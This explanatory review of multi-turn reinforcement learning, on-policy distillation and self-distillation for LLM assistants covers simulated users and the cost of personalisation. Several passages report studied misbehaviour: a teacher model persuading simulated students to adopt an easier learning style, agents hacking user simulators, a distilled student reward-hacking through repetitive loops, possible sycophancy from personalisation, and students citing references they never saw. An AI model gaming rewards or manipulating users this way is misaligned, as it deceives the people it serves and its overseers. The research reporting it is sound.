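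On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit reached 40.6% with Qwen3-8B and 47.0% with Qwen3-32B. Part of its lead over GRPO comes from summarising, which lets an agent continue after its context fills up. A rival method that also summarises but credits all turns equally reached 32.1% and 36.9%. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalties for repeated failures, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 26.5%, and it learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. Crediting randomly chosen turns gave 32.5%, which suggests that the model's own citations were informative. However, the test had only 83 questions, so each one is worth 1.2 percentage points.

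| Method | What it needs | Test and model | GRPO | With turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPO | A checker score at every turn | MATH-500, Llama 8B | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| TRACE | A short known answer and a frozen model | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen 4B | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Self-Credit | The final result and turns that match across rollouts | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen 8B | 27.7% | 40.6% |

The last two rows don't show that Self-Credit is better than TRACE, because the training questions, models and graders all differed. Yin and colleagues trained on other questions from BrowseComp-Plus, while Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions.

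None of the three methods measures exactly how much a turn contributed to the final result. Zhang explains in the survey that this would require restoring the exact situation before the turn, trying another action, and running both versions to the end many times. A written record isn't enough, because it may omit something that affected both the agent's choice and the outcome, such as the state of a server. TCPO restores the situation but checks only the next score. TRACE measures how predictable the answer has become, and Self-Credit measures which turns tend to accompany success.

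### What multi-turn training improves

Trained agents can stay ahead of their starting models even when both get many attempts, but *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) found that they do not choose better actions throughout. The study put Qwen3-4B, before and after GRPO training, in identical situations and compared the quality of the next action. The situations came from a grid game, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move, and a multi-turn programming task, where they could run tests after every step.

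Training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors and keep going. The trained model did better than the untrained one in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in programming. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. From those situations, the trained model went on to complete 51.3% of games, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. Its advantage also grew later in a task.

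This can happen because an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it earns the same final reward as one that avoids the mistake, as long as both finish within the turn limit. During programming training, the reward for finished tasks rose by 0.33 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.10.

This is a problem when turns are limited or mistakes are permanent, as with a bank transfer. With the full ten turns, the trained model solved 59.0% of programming tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. At a quarter of that limit, the trained model solved fewer tasks than the untrained one, 29.2% compared with 34.0%.

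One possible remedy is to assign credit to each turn. Exact values for each move helped in the grid game, but on a tool-use benchmark without such values, two methods with finer-grained credit did little better than GRPO under tight turn limits. A simpler remedy, BudgetMix, varies the turn limit at random during training and gives the agent the number of turns remaining. At a quarter of the full limit, it raised success on programming tasks from 29.2% to 38.1%. It did not reduce success with all ten turns, which was 61.2%.

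### The reliability of simulated users

Training a conversational model over many turns requires a person or a simulated user to reply to it. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation in their user study. For their coding data alone, comparing two replies at each of 2,627 turns, with three continuations for each reply, would take almost 16,000 continuations. Developers can also learn from real users' replies, but with a simulated user they can return to the same point in a conversation and try a different reply as often as training requires. Simulation makes the method practical, but it trains the assistant to satisfy a model of a person.

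One weakness is that simulated users don't stay in character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated patients, students and conversation partners. They measured whether each line fitted the assigned character, whether it contradicted earlier lines, and whether answers to questions about the character's beliefs stayed the same. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model played a patient, only 66% of its lines fitted the character. Simulated patients with depression tended to become cheerful after a few turns.

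An assistant can learn to exploit such changes. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained as a teacher persuaded simulated students to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The reward rose although the teacher had not become better at helping students with their original preferences. Rewarding the simulator for consistency raised its score for staying in character by 21% to 59%, depending on the role. But real people change their minds, and a simulator that never does would teach an assistant that persuasion and explanation have no effect.

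Simulated users can also be consistent but unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian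 English, so an assistant trained with them may serve those users less well.

Repeated training against one simulator can also teach an agent habits that work only with that simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the training reward stayed high, but the agent's performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. Sampling the replies at a higher temperature prevented the decline.

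Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect on real people. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with the same update rule and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

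In tests on real users' requests, giving the role-playing model a variety of personalities helped, but making it larger did not. The fine-tuned simulator did improve with size. It had the largest advantage in creative writing and none in maths and programming, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

CollabLLM is a partial exception, since it trained with a role-playing model and people still preferred the result. Its user study covered only document writing, and CollabLLM used a larger assistant and rewarded every reply separately, so it is unclear why its result differed. Role-playing may be good enough for a narrow task with a definite goal, but Suh and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on it for general conversation.

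*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained a simulator to sound human by rewarding it for fooling a second model that tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When the second model was trained only once, the simulator learned to exploit its mistakes and ended up sounding less natural than it did without the reward. Regularly retraining the second model prevented this, though a gap between the simulator and real users remained.

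*MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a nine-billion-parameter user simulator, trained on human conversations and realistic patterns of behaviour, produced better agents than GPT-5.5 did as the simulator. The advantage held with all nine user models that the agents had not encountered in training, but those users were also simulated. Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators gave a similar ranking to their human study. Such tests are therefore a useful first check, but they could miss a flaw that the simulators share, such as excessive politeness.

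## Teacher grading and learning from users' replies

Turn-level credit still gives every token within a turn the same score. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token the student writes. The teacher can be a larger model, or the student itself given information it lacked when it wrote the answer, such as the user's next message. An assistant that uses the user's next message this way could learn from ordinary conversations, without an answer key, ratings or a simulated user.

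### A score for every token

The student writes an answer in the usual way, and the software records the probability it gave to each token. The teacher then reads the same text and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. The advantage of that token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student is solving 5 + 2 × 3 and wrongly adds first. It writes 7, a token it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.03. Using natural logarithms, the advantage is log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3.0. If the student had multiplied first, an option it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.97, the advantage would have been +0.89. The average over the student's two options is 0.6 × (−3.0) + 0.4 × 0.89 = −1.44, which is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher at that point. Training pushes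 this average up towards zero, where the two models agree.

After "7 × 3 =", the student writes 21 with a probability of 0.98 and the teacher gives it 0.99, so the advantage is only 0.01. GRPO would have penalised every token in the failed rollout equally, but here nearly all of the penalty falls on the 7. The wrong final answer gets none, because 21 correctly continues the mistaken calculation. Thinking Machines found the same pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic, and the teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong answer at the end.

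Scoring text takes the teacher much less compute than generating it, and scoring can begin before a rollout is complete. The detailed feedback also lets the model learn more from each problem. Thinking Machines trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and it roughly matched its teacher's score on AIME 2024. The teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning.

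### Is the signal "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines call this signal "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher gives the behaviour a high probability. But probable text isn't always good text, and a model can give a high probability to something it would hardly ever write itself. For example, if a passage has already repeated a sentence five times, it is reasonable for the model to predict a sixth repetition.

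Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found this problem in long outputs. Their student fell into a loop, and the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens a high probability, so it penalised the loop very little. The gap between the two models' probabilities also became more erratic later in a rollout, where the student had drifted further from text the teacher would write.

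The usual update makes this worse by scoring each token without regard to what follows. A teacher that almost never loops gives a complete looping output a very low probability, so a penalty based on whole outputs should discourage loops. But it would also make the update noisier. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case noise in a token-by-token update grows with the square of the output's length, but with the fourth power if each token's score also counts the rest of the output.

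Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the "unhackable" claim more directly in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They used Qwen3-4B to teach a smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and compared how the two models answered problems from three years of AIME competitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
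| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly and the student learned to favour the kinds of answer the teacher scored highly, but the scores were faulty. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average advantage, the highest-ranked were the most likely to be overlong and repetitive, and almost none were correct. This is partly because most tokens in an ordinary attempt have a negative advantage, while a repetitive loop that both models can easily predict scores close to zero and so ranks higher. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, failed in a similar way.

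This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, so the claim holds only if it means that training makes the student's text more probable under the teacher. Whether this happens depends on the teacher and student. With a different pair, the same researchers raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, and found no severe repetition.

Even the successful training didn't enable the student to solve new AIME problems. Given enough attempts, the original student solved 73 of the 90 problems, including every one that the trained students solved. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation could extend what a model solves, but in their work the teacher wrote the text that the student learned from. The teachers in Cui and colleagues' successful runs were versions of the student that had been through reinforcement learning, so they may have had little new to teach.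 A much stronger teacher could give a different result.

### Repairing the teacher's signal

Some of the trouble arises because two models may split the same text into different tokens. A student may write a marker as three tokens where the teacher would use two, and the teacher then gives the first token a low probability even though the marker is correct. When Fu and colleagues ignored such markers, the student's average maths score rose from 36.4 to 40.7. Their main method, which compares the two models' probabilities for several of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the one the student wrote, scored 41.7. The 19.8% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from a mixed training run and compares the new method with a version that did not ignore the markers.

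Cui and colleagues excluded from training any answer that hit the length limit. This stopped the collapse and raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to the update. A student first fine-tuned on worked solutions did not collapse and reached 16.4%, though it started out better. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes training on the opening of each rollout first and gradually including more, since the teacher's scores are most reliable there.

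It is also unclear how often the student needs to write fresh text. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that collecting the student's rollouts once, before training, can give higher accuracy than continually replacing them. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that the source of the text matters mainly when training minimises the divergence from student to teacher, as in the calculation above. When training minimised the divergence from teacher to student instead, the results were good whichever model wrote the text.

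The teacher's scores are also more useful on some rollouts than others. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues estimated the update that would most increase a student's chance of success and compared it with the update from distillation. The two updates agreed much better on wrong rollouts than on correct ones, where the student was already doing well and the teacher's signal was mostly noise.

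### The user's next message as a hint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do without the separate teacher in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

A model that sees this complaint can usually correct itself, but forgets the lesson when the conversation ends. To make the lesson last, the software puts the original question to the same model again, with the complaint added as a future message that should guide its answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes how probable each token of the old one is, now that the complaint is in view. The advantage of a token is

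log(probability with the user's reply) − log(probability without it).

If the comma after YES had a probability of 0.8 originally and 0.05 with the complaint in the context, its advantage would be log(0.05 / 0.8), or about −2.8. Training would then make the model less likely to continue past YES the next time it gets such an instruction. The word YES itself fits the complaint, so it gets no such penalty. This is a form of self-distillation, which the researchers call self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

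SDPO needs no labels of user satisfaction. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout. But SDPO can't distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones, so users could also steer a model toward bad behaviour.

The researchers also give a theoretical argument that SDPO increases users' satisfaction. They assume that users choose replies according to their satisfaction, and that the model updates its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Under these assumptions, which the researchers describe as idealised, the average advantage of a whole answer equals the user's satisfaction with it minus a correction term. The correction term depends on the answer, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a higher advantage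 means a more satisfied user.

### Training on real conversations

For their first experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. These gave about 50,000 replies to learn from. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the chatbots' messages, so the training was off-policy. The last column of the table shows the results of training on the same number of unfiltered conversations.

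| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and programming) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

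The gains are modest apart from the smaller model's jump on AlpacaEval, and maths and programming got slightly worse in two of the three runs. Two Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any test. Ordinary fine-tuning on the older chatbots' answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying those answers. Unlike fine-tuning, which makes every answer in the data more likely, SDPO can make a bad answer less likely.

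The people in these conversations never used the trained models. Judge models scored the responses on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice the difference.

### Adapting to one user

The second experiment tested personalisation. Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing, and SDPO updated it after the user's replies. A judge then compared its summaries with the original model's. The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the user's tastes switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned.

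Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, working from the same description of the user's tastes. As the user, it was instructed to comment only on those preferences, and as the judge, to ignore factual correctness. The win rates therefore measure how well the summaries matched a short description of a style. They don't show that the summaries were accurate, or that a person would give such clear and consistent feedback.

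The untrained model in these comparisons also had no information about the user's tastes. When Kleine Buening and colleagues put the full description of those tastes in its prompt, it did about as well as the trained model, though the trained model did better for some users. So for a preference that a user can state in one sentence, training achieved roughly what adding that sentence to the prompt would have. Training is more useful when users can't or won't describe what they want.

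In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable with these more complex preferences.

In *PRISM-X* (2026), which did not test this method, real people preferred models fine-tuned on individual users' preferences to a model given information about the user in its prompt. But fine-tuning on everyone's pooled preferences did almost as well. Simulated users' judgements also differed from the real participants'.

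### Which feedback should change the model

A single reply can mix several kinds of feedback. Someone who asked for a short explanation might point out an error, complain about the length, suggest an analogy with a kitchen and then ask for a poem. Being wrong or too long is a fault in any answer to that request. The analogy is a matter of taste, and the poem is a new task. Plain SDPO uses the whole reply as one hint.

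*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates these parts with a method called SLIFT. The model splits each message into single points and labels each one. A point is a Fix if an answer can't fully satisfy the original request without it, and a Spec if it is an optional refinement. Points that give no usable direction are labelled Null and are not used in training. Self-distillation builds Fixes into the model's default behaviour, while a second set of trained parameters handles Specs. This second set takes the request and the draft answer as input, then either leaves the draft alone or outputs what to change.

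Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points in real users' messages as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. If those labels are roughly right, most of what users say in reply shouldn't change how a model responds to everyone.

The researchers used simulated users to compare the methods on MemoryBench, a test of learning from accumulated feedback. SDPO moved the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered that of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 48.7. SLIFT raised the same starting scores to 55.9 and 53.2. Part of its lead comes from being able to revise each draft. A fairer comparison with SDPO is training on the Fixes alone, without the second stage, which gave 51.9 and 51.4. When Ministral3-14B learned the Specs as well as the Fixes as default behaviour, it scored 51.1, so taking in more of the feedback didn't help.

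The results on real feedback were weaker. Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but only about one point in a comparison of answers to new requests from the same source. Lower-quality feedback is one likely reason. A judging model found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones, and the gap hardly changed when Li and colleagues matched the types of task. Experiments with simulated users, including the personalisation results above, may therefore overstate how quickly a model would learn from people.

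### Written hypotheses and reusable styles

Self-distillation stores what the model learns in its parameters, where neither the user nor the developer can read it. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds a written record with a system called HypReflect. From each stretch of conversation, the system infers hypotheses about the user, such as a preference for shorter flights, and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 5. It regularly compares recent sets of hypotheses, merges those that agree and revises those that new evidence contradicts. During self-distillation, the student and teacher both receive the hypotheses, but only the teacher receives the user's next message.

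One test required the model to predict which flight a user would choose, based on the user's earlier choices. Qwen3.5-9B was right 41.7% of the time without training and 46.8% with hypotheses in its prompt. Self-distillation on the raw history reached 74.4%, and HypReflect reached 76.0%. Training did far better than prompting on this test, where users' preferences depended on trade-offs they had never put into words. The hypotheses added little to accuracy.

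The hypotheses' larger benefit may be that people can read and correct them. They also work in other models. When Hwang and colleagues gave the final hypotheses to the untrained model, its accuracy rose to 53.6%. But a wrong hypothesis can do lasting damage, and the researchers warn that a system may take a user's opinions as a preference for agreement and become sycophantic.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on for each of several reusable styles, such as warm, impersonal, concise and thorough, instead of a separate model for each user. A router then picks one style or a combination for each request. In a comparison by a judging model, this system won 61.7% of the time against one that used the same router but described the chosen style in the prompt. The test requests hinted at the preferred style, so the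 router didn't have to discover hidden preferences.

Shen and colleagues also tested a version that updated the add-ons only after answers that needed improvement. It won 61% of comparisons with a version that updated them after every answer. This fits Armandpour and colleagues' finding that a teacher's signal is noisy when the student is already right.

### Damage to long reasoning

Self-distillation can also make a model worse at reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested it on five models trained to reason at length before answering. The teacher was a copy of the student that could see a full solution to each maths problem. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

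To find the cause, the researchers trained the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different teachers.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped when it could not see the solution but not when it could, so distillation in general did not cause the harm. The short training rollouts did not cause it either, since all three trained versions used them. The amount of extra information also mattered, as a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw all the working.

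A teacher that knows the solution can penalise a student for hesitating, even though the student doesn't know the solution and needs to stop and check. In one rollout that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" an advantage of −12.7 where the student was reconsidering its work. It also penalised "wait" and "maybe". After training with the larger informed teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9. The self-distilled models matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did worse when allowed more than 30,000.

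Kaur and colleagues say that this pattern doesn't prove the lost hesitation caused the lower accuracy. They also tested only maths, with worked solutions as the extra information. A user's reply is usually a much shorter hint, which may do less damage, but nobody has tested whether months of learning from replies would weaken a thinking model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%, when the researchers turned thinking off during training and back on for the test.

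*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another side effect, in which students sometimes justified a step by citing a reference solution they had never seen. They picked up this habit from a teacher that had one. The paper proposes adjusting the teacher's internal activity while it scores the student's text, so that it is less likely to mention the reference and more likely to reconsider. This returned both habits to the original model's levels and gave higher accuracy than ordinary self-distillation.

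## How much cheaper personalisation becomes

To adapt a model to a person or a company, the developer pays for training compute, examples of what people prefer, and storing and running a version for each user. Users also have to correct the model until it suits them. A method can reduce one of these demands without changing the others. The best-known savings, ninefold to a hundredfold, are only in training compute, and researchers measured them mainly on mathematics.

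### The saving of 9 to 30 times

This range comes from the October 2025 post in which Thinking Machines described on-policy distillation. The company first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its accuracy on AIME 2024 to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised accuracy to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% by continuing the fine-tuning would take about two million prompts, but it extrapolated this figure from the earlier trend and did not run the training.

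The table gives the cost of each stage in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

| Stage | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, to 60% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Further fine-tuning, to about 70% (estimated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, to 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Distillation takes 1.66 × 10²⁰ operations in total. If someone has already published the teacher's answers, further fine-tuning takes only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, 9 times as many as distillation. If the developer has to generate the answers, the total is 4.9 × 10²¹, about 30 times as many.

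Both ratios leave out the first stage. The figures for further fine-tuning are four times those for the first stage, although two million prompts are five times 400,000, so they must cover only the extra 1.6 million. A developer starting from the base model has to pay for the first stage either way. Thinking Machines don't publish totals that include it, but simple addition gives them. In units of 10²¹ operations, the ratio with published answers is

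(1.5 + 0.38) / (0.17 + 0.38) ≈ 3.4,

and the ratio without them is

(4.9 + 1.23) / (0.17 + 1.23) ≈ 4.4.

So the saving is a factor of 9 to 30 for a developer who already has a suitable fine-tuned model, and about four for one who doesn't.

The true figure could also be higher, because further fine-tuning might stall before it reached 70%, and because the company counted the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher although it used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better. Computers can score many tokens in parallel, so the company also estimates that the ninefold saving would be closer to 18-fold if measured in processor hours. But the comparison uses only one maths test, and it doesn't measure how much compute a model needs to learn what a particular user wants.

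### Two savings compared with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning rather than with further fine-tuning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's outputs. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. With 64 attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning left the score at 90.0% and distillation raised it to 93.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. The tenfold reduction in GPU hours applies only to this last stage of training and excludes the compute used for the earlier stage and for building the teacher.

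Thinking Machines also report using 50 to 100 times less compute in a separate experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Each step also took less compute, because distillation worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

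This is a good measurement of how much faster a model learns when it gets feedback on every token. It is an odd measure of cost savings, because the developer already has the trained model. If reinforcement learning costs 100 units and distillation adds one or two, the total is 101 or 102.

### Independent tests

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of how developers use the method, cites both companies' cost comparisons but adds no measurement of its own.

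In the most thorough outside test, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) compared the two methods at equal numbers of operations. By their count, GRPO uses about 10 operations per student parameter for each token the student generates. Distillation uses the same 10, plus 2 per teacher parameter. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation therefore needs 2.6 times as many operations per token, so it may need more computing than GRPO even if it takes fewer steps.

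When the teacher was a ready-made model, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same amount of compute. The researchers expected distillation to do best on problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved, because GRPO gets almost no signal there. But GRPO still did better on held-out problems of the same kind. Results were mixed on competitions unlike the training problems, with distillation peaking higher in three of eight groups. Distilled students also tended to write longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit, which made every step take more compute. Distillation did better than GRPO when it used one rollout per problem instead of eight, but only on maths.

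The Salesforce results do support the largest saving. When the teacher was the student's own GRPO-trained version, distillation matched it with 50 times fewer operations than GRPO had used, or 6 times fewer with the usual eight rollouts. Liu and colleagues point out the same catch, that training the teacher also takes computing, but they found a case where distillation still saves computing overall. They trained one copy of a model on maths and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student. In total, this used 42% less computing than training one model on both subjects with GRPO to the same accuracy. DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combine specialist models in this way, according to Hugging Face.

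Qwen's tenfold saving has no such support. Liu and colleagues also tried students that had first learned from worked solutions, as Qwen's had, and GRPO still did better. The two groups used different teachers and different units of cost, so their results are hard to reconcile. Distillation was also slower in *SOD* (2026), a study of small agents. It took 36.4 hours to GRPO's 22.7 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 43.9 hours to GRPO's 32.7 for one with 1.7 billion. But GRPO was faster partly because its training collapsed and its outputs became very short.

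The evidence comparing distillation with fine-tuning is also divided. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that distillation used computing much more efficiently than fine-tuning, even between models from different families. After a Llama model was fine-tuned on 400,000 examples, distillation raised its AIME 2024 score from 38.5% to 44.4%. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3-8B-Base without that initial fine-tuning, using roughly equal numbers of operations.

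| | On-policy distillation | Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| MATH-500 | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Operations | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Hours on eight processors | 148 | 57 |

Neither distillation nor fine-tuning was clearly better at maths. Distillation took more than twice as long, but it improved the model much more outside maths, which matters for a personal assistant. The comparison also favours fine-tuning because it leaves out the compute needed to generate the teacher's answers, which could be large. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the opening of each rollout and gradually lengthened it, distillation took 53 hours with almost no loss of accuracy. So distillation's advantage over fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' figures may depend on the student having already gone through a long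 first stage of training.

None of these tests used self-distillation, the method most relevant to individual users. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) added it to GRPO in twelve training runs for agents. Total training time rose from 837 to 996 GPU hours, and the average score fell from 49.7 to 43.1. The tasks were agent benchmarks rather than users' preferences, but the result suggests that feedback on every token may not save money.

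### An assistant for one company

Thinking Machines ran an experiment that they call personalisation, although they adapted the model to their own company rather than to an individual. They wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. Further training on documents teaches a model facts but tends to damage what it learned in post-training. To limit the damage, they mixed in ordinary chat requests with answers from the original Qwen3-8B. They then distilled the original model's behaviour back into the new one, using chat requests unrelated to the documents.

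| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval (checkable instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following, and knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%. No mixture of documents and chat had achieved this without distillation. The teacher was the model as it was before the training, so no separate teacher had to be built.

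The post describes the recovery as cheap but gives no operation counts or hours, so the saving of 9 to 30 times doesn't apply here. The published results also don't include a version that looked up the documents when it needed them. A model that answers 41% of questions about its company's documents would need to look them up anyway.

Computing may not be the main expense in customising a model. Applied Compute, a company that customises models for businesses, trains them on records of real use by giving the teacher a written hint about what went wrong. In *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, Sallade and Scharfstein (2026) say that running the training is relatively easy, and that the hard part is choosing the hints and checking what the model learned from them. In some runs the target behaviour improved within ten steps, but the model had only memorised a narrow set of examples or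 picked up an unrelated habit. They sell tools for this work and give no costs, but a hundredfold cut in computing costs would do little to reduce the total cost of a project that spends most of its money on people.

### Collecting preference data

Synthetic conversations can make the data cheaper. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, built PersonaGym, which generates these conversations. One model plays a user with a set of traits, such as being in a hurry or disliking risk, and another plays the assistant. A third makes the user's messages more realistic by adding typos, leaving out details or making requests contradictory. The software labels a reply a failure if the user then asks for a correction, and a success if the conversation ends there.

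The researchers generated more than 10,000 conversations for about 2,000 invented users. Each conversation took about 17,700 tokens of output, which cost $0.25 at the February 2026 price of GPT-5.2. (The paper's cost table mislabels this figure as a price per token.) Ten thousand conversations would cost about $2,500, while the same number of human conversations would cost $100,000 at the $10 each that Wu and colleagues paid participants in the CollabLLM study.

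That is a fortyfold saving on data, though the comparison is rough because the human conversations were longer writing sessions. Synthetic conversations are also useful only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones, which is often doubtful. Human raters found that 91% of the sampled messages matched the invented user's profile well, but this doesn't show that the messages resemble what real people would write. Even the "real-world" test set consisted of generated conversations that 99 people had edited.

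Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, use synthetic data to avoid collecting ratings from each user. They trained one reward model to read a sample of someone's writing and judge which of two texts is closer to that person's style. A larger model helped produce about 17,200 training comparisons from the work of 63 authors. The reward model can judge texts for a new author from one or a few samples, without further training. It did about as well as much larger models, although the main test covered only five new authors. This method reduces the preference data needed but not the computing, since the developer still has to train a model against the rewards.

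### What each user has to supply

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, 50 interactions were enough to teach a model a simple style, though a language model played the user. A method that first learns from other people can need far less data from each user.

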